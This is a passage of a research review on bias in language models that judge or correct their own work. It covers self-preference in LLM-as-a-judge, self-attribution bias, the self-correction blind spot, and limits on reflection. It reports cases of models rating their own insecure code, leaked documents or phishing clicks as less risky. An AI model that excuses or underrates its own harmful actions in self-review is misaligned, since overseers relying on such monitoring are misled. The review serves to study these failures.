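Researchers have proposed three main explanations for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggest that models recognise their own text and favour it for that reason. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that models favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models choose their own answers because those answers are better. The explanations make different predictions:

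| Explanation | Two equally good answers | Another model's text that is just as familiar | A false label naming the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Favours its own | Still favours its own | Can change the preference |
| Familiarity | Favours the more familiar one | Favours both equally | No effect |
| Real quality | No preference | No preference unless one is better | No effect |

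Chen and colleagues had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, factual and programming questions with known answers. The more accurate models chose their own answers more often, usually with good reason. When exactly one of two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, which the quality of the answers can't explain.

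Apparent self-preference could still come from the difficulty of the question. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it, and if it picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They reran experiments from four earlier studies, using 16 models. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, even though neither answer was the judge's own. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

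Some models still favoured themselves. On 20 maths questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being the better one, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. GPT-4 did the reverse on the kinds of news summary Panickssery and colleagues had studied. Its preference for weaker summaries was 18 to 23 percentage points stronger when another model had written them than when GPT-4 had. This result depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were weaker.

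This test can't separate recognition from familiarity, because another model's wrong answer is neither the judge's own nor likely to be as familiar. Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to token $k$. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Models tend to give their own text a low perplexity, since they wrote it by picking tokens they considered likely.

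The researchers used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' responses. Four of the six models they could measure favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. For most of the six, this preference was about equally strong whether or not the response was their own, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

The explanation remains untested on GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. However, people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, and the responses in the remaining pairs may have been close in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly corrects for quality by comparing the scores a model gives its own responses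 with reference judgements of the same responses.

Panickssery and colleagues asked models which of two summaries they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. Across versions of the models, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels in two summaries, followed the same trend. The researchers see this as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of training models to recognise themselves. But training on any of these tasks could have changed both scores by making the models more or less decisive.

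As a more direct test, they also swapped the labels that named each summary's author. On one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2. Recognition may therefore contribute to self-preference in some cases, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weak.

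### Rating the same code in different parts of a conversation

To keep quality fixed, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same work in different parts of a conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on code, simulated computer use and other tasks. The main experiments compared three formats:

- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in a single response.
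- **Previous turn:** the work appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the work appears in a user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model produced it.

One experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in software projects. The model writes a patch, a change to the code, and the project's tests show whether it works. The researchers selected problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be plausible wrong patches to catch. The models rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale.

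The researchers measured how well these ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $r_{\text{pass}}$ and $r_{\text{fail}}$ are the ratings of a randomly chosen passing patch and a randomly chosen failing one, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

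A model that rated patches at random would have an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always rated passing patches above failing ones would have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a fresh context, 0.89 when it did so in the same turn it wrote the patch, and 0.92 when it did so in a later turn. Leaving ties aside, it rated the failing patch above the passing one in about 1% of pairs in a fresh context, 11% in the same turn and 8% in a later turn.

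The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, perhaps partly because passing patches already had high ratings and had less room to rise. If the model had been equally lenient with every patch, adding one point to each rating, the order of the patches would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC.

The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches for comparison. The appendix doesn't resolve this. In the comparison condition, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. If the caption is right, the two conditions differ in which model did the rating as well as in whether that model wrote the code. This doesn't affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.89, because both figures come from a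 model rating its own patches, in different formats.

Better evidence about the effect of authorship comes from experiments in which each model rated its own patches and the other models' patches. Text is *on-policy* if the model under test generated it, and *off-policy* if it came from elsewhere and the researchers placed it in the model's context. The gap between fresh-context and previous-turn ratings was usually largest for on-policy patches and often small or absent for off-policy ones. The previous-turn format therefore doesn't make models more lenient towards all code.

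In their online summary, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers add that models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards others' when both appeared in a fresh context. So self-preference alone doesn't explain the result. For the effect to occur, the model's work apparently has to appear in its own turn.

It is less clear why this combination matters. The model may recognise the work as its own. Familiarity could also play a part, because a patch is probably easier to predict (lower in perplexity) right after the request that produced it than in a new conversation. One reader of the summary asked how much of the effect came from the steps that led up to the work. The main experiments don't separate these possibilities.

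Self-attribution also affected judgements about safety. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it appeared to have disclosed them itself. Such extreme changes were uncommon, but 5 to 10 times as common as changes in the other direction. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky when they appeared to have clicked it themselves.

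In the computer-use tests, models also rated actions they hadn't produced more leniently when those actions appeared in their own turn, but the results for essays on ethical questions were mixed. The paper's text describes shifts in the model's favour as more common, but its ranking of average changes shows three of the ten models becoming more lenient and seven stricter. The models hadn't written these essays, so the results don't contradict the finding about a model's own work.

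Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently. Studies of self-preference disagree on whether reasoning reduces it. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers over right ones. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with their control for difficulty, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference with reasoning than without it.

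### Telling the model who did the work

The position of a patch in the conversation only implies who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues also tried stating the author directly. They showed the model insecure patches in a fresh context and told it that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. The average ratings were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

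Five months later, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a seemingly different conclusion. To remove differences in writing style, the researchers gave ten models a list of 200 single-sentence story elements. Each model chose the 20 elements it judged most useful for a story, and repeated the task 30 times. The models then rated the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

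Although the selections contained no text written by the models, a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the first experiment, the judges weren't told who had made each selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections lower.

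The researchers then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, and left out two judges that gave nearly every selection similar scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. When they analyzed all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average was 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. This result is compatible with either no average self-preference or a modest one.

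For the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one by the judge and one by another model. They presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | Label names the judge | Label names another model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

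The label changed the score by 0.43 points on average, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled "your own selection". Compared with their scores in the first experiment, six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5.

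Chae and colleagues used anonymous labels because a real model's name also carries a reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), for example, Gemini favoured ChatGPT's writing when the label attributed it to Claude. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that the effect of named labels can depend on the document. When the label named a rival, Claude rated one text 0.77 points higher and Gemini rated a different text 0.28 points lower.

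### Why the two studies differ on stated authorship

The researchers disagree partly about what counts as a small effect. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, Chae and colleagues' main effect would be about 0.7 points, somewhat more than the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues considered minor. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style, the label "your own" raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The code experiment could easily have had an effect of that size.

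The label study could also better detect small effects. It used 4,800 ratings, three for each selection under each label, and estimated one average effect across all ten judges. Khullar and colleagues were mainly looking for larger differences between formats.

The tasks could explain some of the remaining difference. A judge can find a specific fault in insecure code, but deciding whether a list of story elements deserves 4 or 5 for originality is much harder. A judge with less evidence about quality may rely more on the label. This can't be the whole explanation, because research proposals are also hard to judge and the label had only a small effect there. The label raised the proposals' scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so an experiment with a single rating could miss effects that differ between qualities.

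The two teams also tested mostly different models, and newer models may respond differently to labels. But the label study never placed a selection in the judge's own turn, so it shows that a statement of authorship can affect ratings, not that it matters more than position. The code experiments tested both, and position had the larger effect.

The label results suggest that familiarity isn't the only cause of bias, since the same selection should be about equally familiar with either label. Chae and colleagues also argue that familiarity had little effect even without labels, because judges didn't favour the kinds of selection they tended to make. This second argument is weaker because the researchers didn't measure perplexity, and a familiar choice of story elements is not the same as familiar wording.

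### What a fresh context can and can't fix

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. In their code experiment, this format had an AUROC of 0.99. The recommendation also fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in fresh conversations. The label study's results suggest leaving out any statement of who did the work, although the study didn't test this as a remedy.

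A follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler and often takes less computation, because the software can reuse work it has already done on the earlier text. Developers who still want to use one should test it on work the model has just produced. In the code experiment, a test on a fixed set of examples from other sources would have made it appear that the reviewer kept its AUROC of 0.99.

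However, a fresh context doesn't give the model new knowledge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), twelve models judged whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed for its own programs as for those of an unrelated model.

That ratio probably overstates any favouritism. A strong model's programs may fail in ways that are harder to notice, and the misunderstanding that led GPT-5 to write a faulty program could also lead it to approve the program. Such *correlated errors*, where the answering model and the checking model tend to make mistakes on the same cases, can occur even if the judge cannot tell who wrote the code.

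Using judges from different model families may help with both problems. On a separate instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges, each from a different family. This was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it.

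## Why do models correct an error in a user's message but miss it in their own?

Besides rating finished work, a model may have to continue from a mistake in its own turn without being asked to review it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in a user's message and in the model's own turn. Models corrected far more of the errors in the user's message, a gap Tsui calls the *self-correction blind spot*.

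### The same error in two places

In the paper's simplest illustration, a user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, Tsui starts the model's turn with "The answer is 3." and leaves the turn open so the model can continue and correct itself, but it adds nothing. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies that the answer is actually 2.

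The size of the blind spot depends on the ratio of the two success rates:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1-\frac{P(\text{corrected}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{corrected}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in user messages and 20% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 75%, which is the 60-point difference divided by 80%. The division is meant to separate the blind spot from lack of knowledge, since a model that can't solve a problem will miss the error in both places.

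The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- **SCLI5** has 286 very easy questions with wrong answers, such as "C" for the letter that comes after A.
- **GSM8K-SC** has 1,313 grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each worked solution, by misreading the problem, choosing a bad plan or slipping in a calculation.
- **PRM800K-SC** has 448 competition problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had really produced.

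Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that either had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows the models' average accuracy and the blind spot calculated from those averages.

| Dataset | Error in the model's turn (%) | Error in the user's message (%) | Implied blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9 | 91.0 | 45 |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79 |
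| PRM800K-SC | 20.0 | 62.0 | 68 |

Models varied widely in how often they corrected their own errors. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. When Tsui raised the output limit on PRM800K-SC from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's correction rate rose only slightly for errors in its own turn, from 47.5% to 50.9%, but rose from 77.5% to 93.8% for errors in the user's message.

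Some models, including Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, often failed by writing nothing. This suggests that the two versions differ in a way that has little to do with whose error it is. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but when its own turn already contains "The answer is 3.", the reply looks complete and the most likely next step is to end the turn. A model that stops there hasn't corrected the error, but it might have noticed it if it had kept writing.

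### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. Much of the data for this stage is example answers, and the people who write or choose them usually prefer polished ones. The model therefore sees few examples of an assistant correcting its own mistakes.

To check this, Tsui counted sentences that began with words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five ordinary post-training datasets, only about 5–10% of responses contained one. In OpenThoughts3, a dataset written by reasoning models, the median response contained 170. The comparison is crude, because reasoning models write much longer responses and "However" often introduces a simple contrast. But the difference is very large, and reasoning models also had little or no blind spot on the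 benchmark.

A 2026 revision of the paper adds a more direct test, in which fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Such a large effect from a fairly small amount of training would be surprising if the models lacked the necessary knowledge. The result doesn't prove that a lack of such examples caused the blind spot, since training can also make up for a problem that has another cause.

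### What adding "Wait" does

Tsui also tried adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, with no extra training. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. Other words helped less on the harder problems:

| Text added after the error | SCLI5 (%) | GSM8K-SC (%) | PRM800K-SC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
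| "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

With "Wait", some models even did better on their own errors than on errors in the user's message. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.3 70B reached 46.0% on its own errors, compared with 35.9% on the user's.

The word "Wait" contains no information about the right answer, so the models must already have been able to work it out. It makes an objection the natural continuation and stops the model from ending its turn.

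But "Wait" does carry some information, because Tsui added it only after errors. In real use, a developer wouldn't know where the errors were. They could add "Wait" after every answer, but that would also give the model a reason to doubt its right answers. Because the benchmark contains only errors, the 89.3% reduction reflects a higher error correction rate, and the error introduction rate wasn't measured. Earlier experiments with review prompts suggest that the error introduction rate could be substantial.

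### Does the role or the position matter?

Moving an error from the user's message to the model's turn changes both the role of the text and its position, which is now immediately before the words the model is about to write. Tsui acknowledges that the benchmark can't vary role and position independently.

The revised paper looks for the effect of role inside the models. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in a model's hidden states that tracks a particular property of the text. They can then *steer* the model by adding a multiple of that direction $v$ to a hidden state $h$:

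$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. Tsui steered models along a direction that tracks conversational role, and offers it as part of the mechanism behind the blind spot. "Wait" seems to work through a nearly separate pathway. If so, it doesn't work by making the model treat its own text as a user's.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) partly separated role from position by changing only the text around a claim. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept 30 problems per setting in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they first repeated the claim in a user's message, a tool's response or a block labelled as memory in a system message.

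They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, in 12 combinations of model and task. In 10 of these, at least one of the outside roles significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On one set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 93.3% of cases when a user's message repeated it.

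Repeating a claim also draws attention to it. To allow for this, the researchers repeated it at the same position but inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rejection rate of Qwen2.5-72B by only 6.7 points. They also tried setting the claim apart without giving it a role:

| How the claim appears again | Explicitly rejected by Qwen2.5-72B (%) |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 16.7 |
| In square brackets | 33.3 |
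| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7 |
| Between tags that name no role | 40.0 |
| In a memory block in a system message | 70.0 |

Setting the claim apart accounts for up to 23 points of the increase, and the memory block adds another 30 points. These figures are imprecise because they come from 30 problems, but they suggest that role matters as well as position.

However, the relabelling hardly changed the accuracy of the final answers. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure to correct it. Their result is therefore a better explanation of why models don't point out their errors than of the accuracy gap in Self-Correction Bench, where a silent correction counts as a success. Pointing out the error still matters if a person or another program will use the intermediate steps.

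Chen and colleagues also dispute the importance of "Wait". When they put the word at the start of the user's message, it generally didn't help, and GPT-4o gained 20 points with it and 50 without it. The two findings are compatible, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own turn, where it serves a different purpose. A user's message already gives the model something to answer, so the word may add little there.

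Presenting a false claim in an outside role doesn't guarantee that a model will reject it either. In a reversed test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning in 83.3% of cases, but from an outside source in at most 3.3%. It adopted the claim 70% of the time when instructed to treat the memory block as true and not to verify it.

### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way small disturbances spread through a model. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at step $t$. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and the product of these matrices describes the effect over $T$ steps:

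$$J_t=\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}},\qquad F_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}J_t$$

A small disturbance $\delta$ at the start becomes $F_T\delta$ at the end. The *spectral radius* $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying the matrix repeatedly shrinks every disturbance towards zero if $\rho$ is below 1; otherwise, some disturbances don't die out.

The main theorem states that a model has a blind spot if and only if $\rho \geq 1$. It assumes that the matrices $J_t$ are bounded, that each state equals the previous one plus a differentiable update, and that the largest eigenvalue isn't repeated. A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait". If $\kappa$ measures how strongly a word disturbs the hidden state, on a scale from 0 to 1, the word triggers correction if and only if

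$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

A fourth assumption, which limits the size of each training update, is needed only for a separate theorem about reinforcement learning.

Standard results on spectral radius support the claim about disturbances, but the inference from that claim to a blind spot is weak. The proof assumes that a model can't detect an error whose effect persists, but a lasting effect might equally make the error easier to detect. The proof also treats an error in the model's own turn as a disturbance of its hidden states, and an error in a user's message as fixed text. In Self-Correction Bench, both are fixed text that the researcher inserted.

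The assumption about states is also doubtful. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its update to the state from the previous layer, not to the state from the previous token.

Another problem with the second theorem is that it gives a useful threshold only when $\rho$ is below 1, but by the first theorem, such a model has no blind spot to remove. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" for $\rho \geq 1$, but they explain the success of "Wait" by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their estimate of 0.243 for the word. In the proof, they also derive that $\kappa$ must be *below* the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it.

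The paper reports experiments in which $\rho$ was above 1 for models with large blind spots and below 1 for reasoning models. That pattern would be interesting even without a sound theory, but the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It gives a blind spot of 64.5% across its four language models, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models, yet its results for the individual models average about 36%. The theory is therefore not yet a good reason to prefer one explanation of the blind spot over another.

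### Mistakes the models made themselves

The errors in the main benchmark are off-policy, meaning that the tested model didn't generate them. The model probably wouldn't have made most of them itself. It can often solve the problem correctly and then detect that the inserted text conflicts with its solution.

The revised paper also tests mistakes the models had made themselves. Even when Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. By comparison, they had corrected 62% to 91% of the errors inserted into user messages, depending on the dataset.

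The likely reason is correlated errors, meaning that a model tends to miss the same mistakes it makes. The test contains only problems the model had already got wrong, so it mainly fails because it can't detect the error, whether in a user's message or its own.

The blind spot can still be large in such a case because it is a ratio. Suppose a model corrects 8 of 100 errors in a user's message and 4 of the same errors in its own turn. Its blind spot is 50%, but removing it would correct only four more errors. Tsui therefore describes the 64.5% as a property of the benchmark's design. It isn't an estimate of how many everyday mistakes a model could correct if it treated them as a user's.

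This also limits how much a new conversation can help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a new conversation partly because of the blind spot, though it doesn't measure it directly. A new conversation should help most with mistakes that are easy to check separately, like the false claims that GPT-4 rejected when it saw them in one.

### Recovering in the middle of a solution

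A study from the month before Tsui's paper seems to contradict it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports "robust" self-correction of inserted errors. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then changed one detail, such as a number or an operation, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

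In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued the solution by correcting the figure to the 1.2 given in the problem, and reached the right answer. In another, Carla downloads a file at 2 GB per minute, but the altered solution used 5. QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, kept using 5 and answered 76 minutes instead of 160.

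| Model | GSM8K, unaltered (%) | GSM8K, altered (%) | MATH-500, unaltered (%) | MATH-500, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

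Apart from R1, the models lost an average of 61.6 points on GSM8K. "Robust" overstates how well they did, especially for the three smallest models, which recovered on only about one problem in ten.

The measurements are close to Tsui's. Two models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B recovered on 43.1% of the GSM8K problems here and 27.5% in Tsui's test, while Qwen 2.5 72B recovered on 41.8% here and 58.0% in Tsui's. For the five non-reasoning models, the altered score is on average 75% lower than the unaltered score. The corresponding figure from Tsui's GSM8K averages is 79%, although Tsui compares against the success rate for errors in user messages.

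The two papers disagree mainly because they compare these results with different baselines. Silver and colleagues compared theirs with earlier research in which models seemed hardly able to correct themselves, so recovering without a prompt in 40% of cases looked impressive. Tsui compared similar rates with the 88% rate at which models corrected errors in a user's message. Silver's team never put the errors in a user's message, so their study can't show whether models have a blind spot for their own errors.

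Some differences in design probably made recovery easier in Silver and colleagues' study. The altered text stops partway through a solution, so the model has to keep writing. The model also hasn't given an answer yet, and Tsui found a larger blind spot after a model had given one. Many of the alterations contradict the problem, so the model can fix them by rereading it. When an alteration changed the number of servings in a carton of ice cream from 15 to 20, Nemo 12B divided by 15 without comment. Silver and colleagues warn that the errors they introduced may be unusually easy to detect.

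Even reasoning models have more trouble with harder errors. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted complete wrong solutions by a small, error-prone model into the reasoning of related models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a great deal, but the models still did much worse than when they solved the problems from scratch.

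The same models also struggled to recognise these wrong solutions when a prompt asked whether they were correct. They were better at solving the problems than at judging the solutions, although the judging prompt told them not to solve the problem first. So a blind spot for their own text can't explain all of the low recovery rate. Part of it comes from the difficulty of finding a mistake in a long, plausible argument, wherever it appears.

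## Can reflection improve an answer in principle when nothing new is learned?

Weak models or poorly written prompts might explain many of the failures so far. A more fundamental objection is that review without outside help can't work for any model, because the model gets no new information between its first answer and its second.

### The argument from information theory

Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If the true answer $T$ to a question takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy in bits is $H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits. The *mutual information* between $T$ and an observation $X$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces this uncertainty on average:

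$$I(T;X) = H(T) - H(T\mid X)$$

If $X$ rules out two of the four options and leaves the others equally likely, it carries 1 bit about the answer. The *data processing inequality* applies to a chain $T \to X \to Z$, in which $Z$ depends on the truth only through $X$:

$$I(T;Z) \leq I(T;X)$$

No calculation on $X$, however clever, can produce a $Z$ that carries more information about $T$ than $X$ did.

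In self-correction, $X$ is the question together with the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The model computes its first answer, critique and revision from $X$ and some random draws that are unrelated to the correct answer. The critique therefore can't contain any information about the correct answer that wasn't already in $X$. The same limit applies to ten rounds of critique or a debate between copies of the model, because they start from the same $X$. It doesn't apply to the result of running a program, which comes from outside the chain.

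Huang and colleagues also argue that if a model is well aligned and its first prompt is well designed, its first answer should already be the best response to that prompt, given how tokens are chosen. A request for review lengthens the prompt but may add nothing that helps with the question, and it can pull the model towards an answer that suits the question and the request together. This would explain why accuracy often falls. The inequality alone doesn't explain the fall, since a model could ignore a useless critique.

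### Working out what the question already contains

The inequality limits how much anyone could extract from the question and the weights, but a model may extract much less than that in one attempt. One example is writing 8051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. The number determines the answer, 83 × 97, so the inequality allows 100% accuracy. Finding the factors still takes a search, and someone who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the 23rd division. Checking a guess takes one multiplication. For example, 79 × 101 is 7979, so that guess is wrong. A model that guesses, multiplies and guesses again can end up with the right factors without learning anything from outside.

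Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this reply into a definition. They measure information by how well a limited set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can use it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid X)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve after seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest without seeing $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the data processing inequality no longer holds. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a program that only handles ordinary language gets almost nothing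 from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, although it doesn't increase the mutual information.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also traces the puzzle to the assumption of unlimited computation. The paper points out that two primes followed by their product are easier to predict than the product followed by the primes, although both orders contain the same information. The researchers also trained language models on rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Models that predicted the later row from the earlier one reached the theoretical limit, but models that predicted the earlier row from the later one consistently fell short of it.

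This reply supports extra computation in general, and critique is only one kind. A model could use the same number of tokens on a longer first answer or on several separate ones. The reply also holds only if the model can work out the answer.

Reflection can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Picking one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits of information, and if training provided none of it, reflection could at most lead the model to answer "I don't know".

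*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes the same distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can't determine from its training data, and systematic ones such as arithmetic. Many factual questions probably fall in between, because a model may have learned a fact but fail to recall it for a particular prompt.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept that search can make existing information accessible. But they warn that if the same family of models makes the proposals and judges them, a rising score may reflect growing agreement with itself rather than competence. They mainly discuss models that learn from their own output, but the warning also applies to a model that reviews its own answer.

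### Sharpening: reaching the model's most probable answer

A model's first answer is not necessarily its best, because models pick tokens one at a time and can miss the complete answer to which they assign the highest probability. Suppose an answer can begin with A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations each have a probability of 0.5. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with a total probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The most probable complete answer starts with B and has a total probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

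Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this gap in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. (This is Audrey Huang, not Jie Huang, the first author of the 2023 experiments.) They define *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a high self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone. The score could be the model's assessment of its own response, or how often an answer recurs in repeated samples, as in majority voting. Their theorems use the simplest choice, the log probability of the whole response. As with factoring, calculating this for a given response is easy, but finding the response with the highest value can be intractable.

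Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y^*(x)$ be its most probable response. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, for prompts from a distribution $\mu$,

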